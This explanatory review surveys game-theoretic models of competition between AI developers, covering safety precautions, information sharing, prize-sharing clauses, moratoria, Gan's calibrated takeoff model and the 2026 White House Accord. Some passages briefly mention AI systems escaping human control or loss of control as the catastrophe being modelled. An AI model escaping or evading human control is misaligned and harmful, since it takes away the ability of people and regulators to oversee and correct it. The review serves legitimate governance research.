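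Making every team's capability public has two opposite effects on safety. A leader that sees it is far ahead no longer needs to take risks. At µ = 1, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead in a quarter of races and is then completely safe. But a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions heavily. With a gap of 0.05, its safety level is only 0.1.

As µ grows, the second effect matters more. With private information, a dangerous race requires every team to be weak, and Armstrong and colleagues show that the probability of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, a dangerous race only requires the best two teams to be close together, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams, doubling µ from 4 to 8 therefore divides the risk by four in the private case and by about two in the public case.

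With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the order reverses at µ = 5/3. When enmity is 1, the two cases are equally risky up to µ = 1, and public information is riskier above that. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to share what they know when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

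This result is about what teams know of one another's capabilities. The teams never see one another's safety levels before choosing their own, so the model gives no reason to keep safety practices secret or refuse inspectors. An inspection could still do harm in the model if it also revealed that two teams were almost equal in capability.

### Changing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues listed several possible refinements to their model, including uncertain information, different enmities between different teams and choices that change over time, but they thought the simple version was enough to give useful insights. Bova and colleagues make a similar defence, and expect their own conclusions to hold in many related models. They also acknowledge an objection by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who worry that describing AI development as a race encourages people to treat it as one. Bova and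 colleagues mostly write of a "competition" instead.

The main technical criticism of the 2013 model is its assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption because research involves luck. They model two states using a contest success function, in which a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves the odds. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 73% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model with public information.

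Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because teams gain less from cutting precautions when a small advantage does not settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in the no-information and private-information cases, making the race more decisive, so that luck matters less, always raises the risk unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

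Two of the 2013 results still hold after this change. Greater enmity never makes states safer, and states that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. The comparison between private and public information is less robust. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. For the same values, the 2013 formulas, in which luck plays no part, put the risk at about 49% with either private or public information. So even where public information is riskier, the difference may be small. Because their model has only two states, Emery-Xu and colleagues cannot test how the number of rivals affects the risk.

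In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. But a developer that is behind may also run dangerous tests or release dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions, the risk rises. Each team then has less reason to give up speed for precautions, because its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

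The 2013 model understates the danger, sometimes by a lot, because it counts only the winner's precautions. With two teams, no information, µ = 2 and e = 1, it gives a risk of zero. If both teams' precautions count equally, and there is still no luck, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% risk.

In the model, each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. If complete safety set a team back half a point instead of a whole one, the race would be equivalent to one in which µ is twice as large. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, this change lowers the risk from 33% to 8% with private information and from 42% to 23% with public information.

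Some precautions may not slow a team down, for example because a more reliable system is also easier to develop. Teams would take these without any rule, and the race would pressure them to skimp only on the others. If the precautions that don't slow teams down were enough to reach a safety level of 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20%.

In the 2013 model, research that makes safety easier to achieve never raises the risk. However, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a later model of the trade-off between safety and performance, suggests that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

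In the model, each team sets its safety level once and keeps it until the race is over. A real developer can become more careful as its systems become more dangerous, or react when a rival becomes less careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds of development, in which a participant that takes precautions half the time runs the risk of disaster only half the time.

Repeated choices could change the model's result about information in particular. In the 2013 model, a team can use knowledge about its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. In a longer race, it could also use that knowledge to restrain itself for as long as the others do. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The 2013 result therefore doesn't show that secrecy is safer in general.

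In the 2013 model with public information, a larger gap between leader and follower never makes the leader less safe. The effect of the gap may differ in a dynamic model. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

The 2013 model has no customers who can refuse to buy an unsafe system and no regulators who can stop a team from deploying it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover a developer's carelessness, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a chance of more than about 15% would make care the best response to a careful rival.

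This remedy works only if customers can recognise the danger before it causes a disaster. A regulator could instead set a minimum level of safety. If it enforced a minimum of 0.9 on every team, the risk in the 2013 model could not exceed 10%, whatever the teams knew about one another. The result that competition lowers safety therefore applies to developers whom neither customers nor governments restrain.

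In the 2013 model, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster need not mean extinction, because one that led to a complete ban on the technology could also affect all the teams equally.

In *To regulate or not*, by contrast, the risk falls only on the participant that skimps on safety. Under the same assumption, the race in the 2013 model with public information becomes safer. If a loser gets 1 − e whether or not the winner fails, the runner-up has less reason to overtake a careless leader, and the leader's safety level becomes 1 − e + ∆, again capped at 1. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, but does not change at an enmity of 1.

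Rivals may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when one state fears it less, its opponent becomes less careful too, because it has to keep up. They suggest this could happen when a democracy races against an autocracy. On average, safety rises or stays the same as disasters become worse for the states in the race.

Another recent paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), departs from the 2013 model by letting the loss from a disaster exceed the gain from winning, and it argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The 2013 formulas can also represent such losses if the disaster is equally bad for every team, because only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a team, a rival's safe victory 0 and a disaster −900. Compared with winning, the team is 100 worse off if the rival wins safely and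 1,000 worse off if there is a disaster, so its enmity is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

When enmity falls from 1 to 0.1, the risk for five teams at µ = 2 drops from 60% to zero if the teams know nothing, from 67% to about 3% if each knows its own capability, and from 67% to about 12% if capabilities are public. Bova and colleagues show that sharing the prize works like a reduction in enmity. The highest risk figures from the 2013 model therefore depend on developers that would find a rival's safe success almost as bad as a catastrophe.

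## What the winner gains and what losing costs: the prize and enmity assumptions

The 2013 model represents enmity as a single number that combines three things: how much a safe system is worth, how much of that value goes to whoever finishes first, and how much a developer minds a rival's success for its own sake. Each affects the incentive to cut safety in a different way.

### Value, share and dislike

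The earlier prisoner's dilemma between two developers can separate the prize assumption from the enmity assumption. The winner gets 100. Doubling this prize doubles every payoff, so each developer's best choice stays the same.

The value of the system affects developers' choices only if they also face a loss that does not grow with that value. Suppose each developer also loses 50 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If the system is worth 100, a developer with a careful rival can expect 45 from care and 43.5 from carelessness, so mutual care is an equilibrium. If the system is worth 200, the developer can expect 92.5 from care and 99.5 from carelessness, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

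If the extra loss is removed and the second developer to finish keeps a share of the value, care is the best response to a careful rival once that share exceeds about 23%, and to any rival once it exceeds about 43%. The system is worth as much as before, but the prize, which is what a developer gains by finishing first instead of second, is smaller. At a share of 23%, the first developer gets 77 out of 100 and the second gets 23, so the prize is 54.

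A developer that earns nothing if it loses may still welcome a rival's safe success, for example because it values the medical research that would follow. If it values that success at more than about 30% of its own, it will respond to the rival's caution by being more cautious itself. A developer that expects its rival to misuse the technology regards even the rival's safe success as bad, so it races harder. A contract can change how developers divide the value, but it cannot easily reduce their distrust of each other.

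### A catastrophe that drops out of the comparison

In the example above, a loss of 50 to both developers made them more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared loss may deter nobody, however large it is. The paper describes two players close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform all human cognitive tasks. Its main case is the United States and China.

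The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. A player would rather lead than follow whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, or in other words whenever the expected prize exceeds the cost of deploying. Tan calls the value of V at which the two are equal the pre-emption threshold:

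V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A player that considered deployment on its own merits would use a different threshold. It would deploy only if the leader's payoff were above zero, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The table shows an invented case in which the system is worth 50, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80% and the follower gets no share.

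| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from being beaten | Pre-emption threshold | Value at which deploying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 2,000 | −370 | −400 | 12.5 | 512.5 |

In both rows, deploying first is worth 30 more than being beaten. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the break-even value but doesn't change the pre-emption threshold, so the suicide region grows.

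Tan also calculates when a planner maximizing the two players' combined payoff would deploy. The planner counts D twice, and in the first row would wait until the system was worth 112.5. This is a joint-profit optimum, so it counts only the two players. Including bystanders would raise the figure.

Tan concludes from the same algebra that "warning shots", disasters short of a global catastrophe, will not slow the race by themselves. Such an event may convince players that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect the pre-emption threshold. A warning shot could still lead governments to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing a liability that only the deploying player pays and that therefore does not cancel out.

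A warning shot could also change players' estimates of π, which does affect the threshold. If they lowered their estimate of the chance of safety from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double to 25. Even so, a player in the example would deploy at any chance of safety above 20%, because its only alternative is to let its rival deploy.

The result depends most on that assumed alternative. Tan compares deploying with being beaten and leaves out the case in which neither player deploys. If that case is worth 0 to both, each would prefer it to the −10 it gets from deploying first. Tan argues for leaving it out because the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration as given.

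The cancellation also requires the two players' systems to be equally dangerous. If their chances of safety differ, the leader's advantage includes an extra term, D multiplied by the difference between its own chance and its rival's. A player that puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains an extra 20 from deploying first when D is 200, or 200 when D is 2,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The players who most fear a catastrophe and most trust their own precautions therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. If a player thinks its rival is more careful, the term is negative and gives it a reason to hold back, which grows with D.

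Finally, the result holds only if waiting makes no one safer. Tan lets the chance of safety rise with research time but compares the two payoffs at a single moment, so a follower that waits faces a rival's system as dangerous as its own would have been. If one player's restraint gave the other more time for testing, the harm from a catastrophe would again affect the comparison.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

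*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute preprint that sorts races into four cases, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two countries. In its model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses gives safety complete priority but can still win, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the preprint bases on surveys of AI researchers.

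If both states make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−∆/σ))

Here ∆ is the size of the state's lead, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The function is logistic, so the chance of winning is 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. Racing against a state that pauses adds 0.15 to the lead, so if σ is 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

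A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and when W is 0, it does as well as the winner. Applying the preprint's formulas to two states that are level gives these results:

| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Cost C above which pausing is the best response to a pause | Cost C above which pausing is best even against a racer |
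|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is an equilibrium if each state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race is also an equilibrium, so the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. Both thresholds fall when the winner gains less or when the outcome is harder to predict.

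A clear lead can undermine a moratorium. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and one state leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. When C is 2, for example, the laggard would break a mutual pause that two evenly matched states could sustain.

The preprint argues that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but cannot establish whether any government puts C above 1.6. The preprint describes the room for a moratorium as currently limited and predicts that additional players would shrink it.

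### Why the two models disagree

Tan's comparison and the moratorium model differ on whether a player's own choice changes the chance of a catastrophe, not on how bad one would be. In Tan's comparison, the chance is 20% whether a player leads or follows, so D has no effect. In the moratorium model, when the states are level and σ is 0.1, the chance is zero if both pause, about 12% if one races and 15% if both do.

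A state whose rival is pausing therefore adds 12 percentage points of risk by racing, and a C of 1.6 is enough to deter it. A state whose rival is racing lowers the risk by less than 3 points by pausing, so C has to reach 8.9 before pausing is worthwhile. If a state that paused were just as likely to cause a catastrophe as one that raced, C would cancel out here too.

Tan's model omits the case in which neither player deploys, and adding it brings the two models closer together. If both players get 0 in that case, a player that trusts its rival to wait will deploy only when the leader's payoff is positive. That payoff is negative in the suicide region, so racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria there, which makes it an assurance game. Tan thinks that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in an assurance game an agreement can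 work without changing them if each player can check that the other is keeping to it. Mutual restraint remains an equilibrium only while the system is worth less than the break-even value.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the same point with a simpler game in which each side builds or pauses. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that trusts the other to pause will pause too once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a side cannot lose to a rival that has paused. Fear of losing does affect how much trust a side needs before it will pause.

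Tan reports that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a similar result, finding that cooperation becomes stable when the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan reconciles the two papers by arguing that Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe players who have not yet started to race. But a race that has started can stop if each player believes the other will stop, so whether Tan's result applies depends on what the players can credibly promise and verify.

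Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would make great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. On this view, the military advantage that makes winning attractive also makes racing more dangerous, and cooperation depends on trust. A company that loses a market does not face conquest, so results about states that fear subjugation do not apply directly to rival firms.

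### Sharing the prize in advance

If the prize drives the race, developers could agree beforehand to divide it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a company promises to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 model to test whether it would raise safety and whether companies would sign it.

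In their version, the winner donates a fraction τ (tau) of its prize. The companies may not value the donation as highly as the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", d, which is 0 if the donation is as good for them as winning and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause has the same effect on safety as multiplying the enmity between companies by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose that two companies know each other's capabilities, that µ is 2 and that enmity is 0.5. Without a clause committing them to donate any of the prize, the chance of disaster is about 23%. If they pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk to about 13%. If they pledge all of it, the risk is zero.

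The companies gain as well. Before they learn their capabilities, each can expect a payoff of 0.58 without the clause, 0.67 if they pledge half and 0.8 if they pledge everything. They give up profit but lose less of it to disasters. At these settings, a company would accept a full pledge if its donation enmity were at most about 0.42. With five companies the race is more dangerous, and the limit rises to about 0.67. That is higher than their enmity towards one another, so they would sign even if they liked the causes less than a rival's victory.

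The clause works because the loser values the donation, not because the winner keeps less. If both companies considered the donation as bad as a disaster, d would be 1 and the formula would leave enmity unchanged. The winner would have less to gain, but also less to lose in a disaster.

A company that already knows it is ahead may have less reason to sign. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. With a donation enmity of 0.2, a pledge of about 45% would let it choose complete safety, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.91. But a leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe would only lose money by signing. Bova and colleagues find that companies usually still have a reason to support the clause after learning their positions, although the leader would want to renegotiate for a smaller pledge.

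Bova and colleagues assume that the windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can refuse to sign and still benefit from the others' restraint. The clause also depends on the winner paying, and they acknowledge O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that a company with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

The target is more demanding in Tan's model because the share goes to the rival and has to offset the full loss from a catastrophe. In the invented example with D at 200, the follower's share must reach 44% before the suicide region disappears, and this share approaches 50% as D grows. If rival companies promised to split their revenue almost equally, they would also have less reason to make better products, and neither model includes this effect.

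### Is AI winner-take-all?

How much sharing is needed depends on how much of the value the winner would otherwise keep. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines whether an early lead in AGI could become permanent. In its model of two economic blocs, better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the lead.

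Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached this gap from 46% to 62% but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

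These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. In about 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI technology reinforced itself, as it might if AI systems improved their successors. Sytsma's range for this effect makes it positive in about five-eighths of all runs, which implies that roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. The model treats each bloc as one competitor, so a bloc could pull far ahead while the companies inside it overtook one another.

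In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line. In their view, a leader in military AI could win for good only by disabling its competitor, and commercial leads do not last because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach succeeded, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has described campaigns in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

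Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects, meaning that users gain little from choosing the same product as everyone else. Customers can switch to a cheaper or faster model, and the laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. This turnover is evidence that leads in capability are short, but it is weaker evidence about profit, since a company that loses first place may keep its customers, and one that regains it may not win back those it lost. Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where success depends on factories and on skills that are hard to copy.

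If they are right, the prize is smaller than most race models assume, and developers have less to gain by cutting safety. But leaks also keep rivals close together, which gives developers more reason to cut it. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, so if leaks halve both, safety stays the same. Developers also act on the prize they expect, so a mistaken belief that the winner will take everything is enough to make them race.

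The main exception that Arbel and Tokson consider is self-improving AI, which dominates Sytsma's simulations. They doubt that it would give a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish, hardware and electricity would limit progress, and a competitor could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

Faster progress would make the same lead more valuable. A follower six months behind is half as capable as the leader if capability doubles every six months, but one sixty-fourth as capable if it doubles every month. We therefore cannot judge the size of the prize from a lag in months without also knowing how fast the technology is improving.

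## A calibrated race and what a common rule would gain

The models described so far show which way competition pushes developers, but not how much time a common rule would add or how much danger it would remove. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates both for a race among three developers. The numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

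The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer chooses one share for capability research for the whole period, and the rest goes to serving customers.

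### The value of a month of delay

In Gan's model, the monthly hazard of catastrophe has two sources. Running a system of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it runs, and each step up to a stronger system is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. In the calibration, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%.

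Going more slowly therefore has two opposite effects. Developers know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer there. To compare the effects, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period. If the total is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is again the mathematical constant, not enmity. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H:

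V = H′(x) / τ(x)

Here x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, H′(x) is the rate at which H rises with x, and τ(x) is the rate at which raising x saves months.

At full speed, H is about 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe, and V is 8.3% a month. One more month of delay would lower H by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73%. The extra safety knowledge would lower H by about 0.108, and the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.026. If developers learned nothing from safety research, only the effect of longer exposure would remain, and delay would make a catastrophe more likely.

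V is lower when development is already slow. In the calibration, V falls from 8.3% a month when developers put half their computing power into capability research to 0.25% a month when they put in 0.06% of it.

### Three hurdles

Developers slow down until another month of delay is no longer worth what they give up for it. The hurdle, Gan's term for the minimum value that justifies another month of delay, depends on who is choosing and what they stand to lose.

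A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If there is none, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. A developer's expected payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first term is the chance that the industry avoids a catastrophe. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate of r over the T months the developer takes to finish. In the third, p is the developer's chance of winning the prize. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much an early finish matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time.

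Suppose there are three developers (N = 3), with B = 1 and Π = 3. The industry has 6 at stake, and the prize is half of it (π = 1/2). When the developers are level, each can expect 2 if there is no catastrophe. The discount rate is 0.25% a month.

Under a common rule, all developers slow down together. A month of delay reduces each developer's payoff by 0.25% but leaves its chance of winning unchanged, and the industry gets the whole reduction in hazard. The hurdle is therefore r, or 0.25%.

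Suppose that each developer chooses for itself, but a lottery awards the prize. A developer that waits a month still loses 0.25%. But it is responsible for only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting reduces H by only V/3. Waiting is worthwhile only if V/3 is at least 0.25%, so the hurdle for V is Nr, or 0.75%.

In a race, waiting also lowers the developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. With a prize of 3, this costs it 0.05 out of an expected 2, or 2.5%. Adding the 0.25% from discounting gives 2.75%, and V/3 must be at least that large. The hurdle is therefore 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. The general formula is

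Nr + κ(N−1)π

A racing developer thus accepts another month only if that month reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as a common rule would require. The two hurdles differ by 8 points. The hazard externality accounts for (N−1)r, or 0.5 points, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

### What the rule would gain

| Situation | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
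|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06% is further from a complete halt than it sounds, because Gan assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Over 69 months it grows about 2,900-fold, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than the developer's entire computing power at the start. The growth assumption is strong, since developers might not keep buying chips at that rate if they could use so few of them for research.

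In the example, the common rule more than triples each developer's expected payoff, from about 0.48 to 1.59. The rule would still need enforcement, because a developer that secretly went back to 50% would raise its own expected payoff to about 2.24 and the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 39%.

The last row of the table may be the most relevant to a rule that binds only American companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. With at most a year of delay, the common rule lowers the risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

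The same year of delay might reduce risk further if it were better timed. The AI Futures Project objects that a constant limit on research computing adds most of its time early on, when systems are weak and delay is less useful. In Gan's calibration, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which developers at full speed cross in about three months. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, compared with 47% under the best constant share.

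### How much of the race comes from the prize

Removing the contest for the prize while keeping the hazard externality lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. A common rule, which removes both, lowers it to 6%. Measured this way, the contest accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule.

The contest accounts for less of the difference in risk if the hazard externality is removed first. Each developer then still competes for the prize but counts all the hazard that its own research adds, so its hurdle is 2.75% instead of 8.25%. It puts 3.1% of its computing power into capability research, and the risk is 33%. Removing the contest next lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, a drop equal to 39% of the full difference. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

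The two causes multiply, so neither figure is the true share. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs a hazard reduction three times as large before it will give up any advantage. A 2.5% loss from worse odds therefore adds 7.5 points to the hurdle.

Gan repeats the calculation for a race that starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
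|---|---|---|
| Value of a month at racing speed | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Research share if a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if developers count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Contest's part of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of the difference, removed second | 39% | 20% |
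| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality matters more on average than the prize. If full speed carries a risk below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past a 50% share, so the prize is not needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though they were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff.

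### When one developer slows down alone

If one developer adopts the common rule's share of 0.06% and the other two respond as they like, those two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop that is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. If one developer instead slows only to 10%, it achieves 30% of the gain from holding everyone to 10%.

Most of that reduction comes directly from the developer that slows down, since it creates a third of the hazard. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61%. They slow down too, because each now has only one serious competitor and so gains less from another month of speed. The restrained developer's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though the world is safer.

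When developers are nearly level, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if Π/B is greater than N(N−2). With three developers this threshold is 3, exactly the value Gan assumes for Π/B, so the others would not change their speed. With four developers the threshold is 8, and at the same prize the others would speed up.

### Two assumptions about adding developers

The effect of adding developers depends on how each one contributes to the hazard. Gan first assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers, so each accounts for less of it as more join. Under this assumption, the hurdle rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk, while four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows,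 and run an 81% risk.

Alternatively, each additional developer may bring its own hazard. Each developer then takes into account the same fraction of the danger it creates, however many rivals it has, and the hurdle barely changes. It is about 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. With more than three developers, each slows down slightly, because a prize of fixed size is a smaller part of what the industry has at stake. Total risk still rises with every added developer up to five, the largest number Gan tests, because there are more dangerous projects.

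### Publishing every finding

If all developers in the model published their capability findings immediately and completely, they would slow to the same speed as under the common rule, without anyone limiting them.

Publication removes the contest because no developer can get ahead when its rivals learn everything it learns. It also removes the hazard externality. When one of three developers does more research, the shared frontier advances a third as far as if all three did, so the developer gets a third of the benefit from finishing earlier and adds a third of the hazard. Because both shrink by the same factor, it weighs V against r, as it would in setting a common rule. Publication brings the average research share down to 0.06%, whereas awarding the prize by lottery would leave it at 0.33%.

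Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this. A publisher that delays release has a lead until then, research that stays private restores part of the race, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan also considers only the danger of AI systems escaping control, which leaves out the harm that criminals or hostile governments might do with published methods.

The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning more narrowly. It suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research whose results they must publish. A company that used this share for capability research would be using its own computing power to produce results its competitors could also use, so regulators would not have to decide what counts as safety. But companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which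 would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project is also less supportive of publishing all AI research if the United States does so alone.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor its models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

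The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. It also does not limit the speed of development.

Gan therefore concludes that it would not slow the race. Every developer remains free to choose its research share, so the hurdle stays at 8.3%. Audits could still make the race safer by increasing safety research, but developers would respond by going faster. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing developers would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. The risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

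The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. When each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at an unchanged speed falls from 75% to 63%. But developers raise their research share to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the gain.

This analysis treats audits only as a way to get more or better safety research, and Gan does not model the monitoring itself. Audits would also slow a company down if its board held back a model until engineers had fixed a fault. In an assurance game, audits could help developers trust one another, although the Accord does not require companies to publish the results.

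The government and the signatories have since begun to carry it out. Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. None of the reported milestones concerns the pace of development.

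The Accord leaves room for its commitments to become law later. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles. Gan's objection would also apply to such a law, because the law would make the audits compulsory but let each developer choose its speed. The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust concerns.

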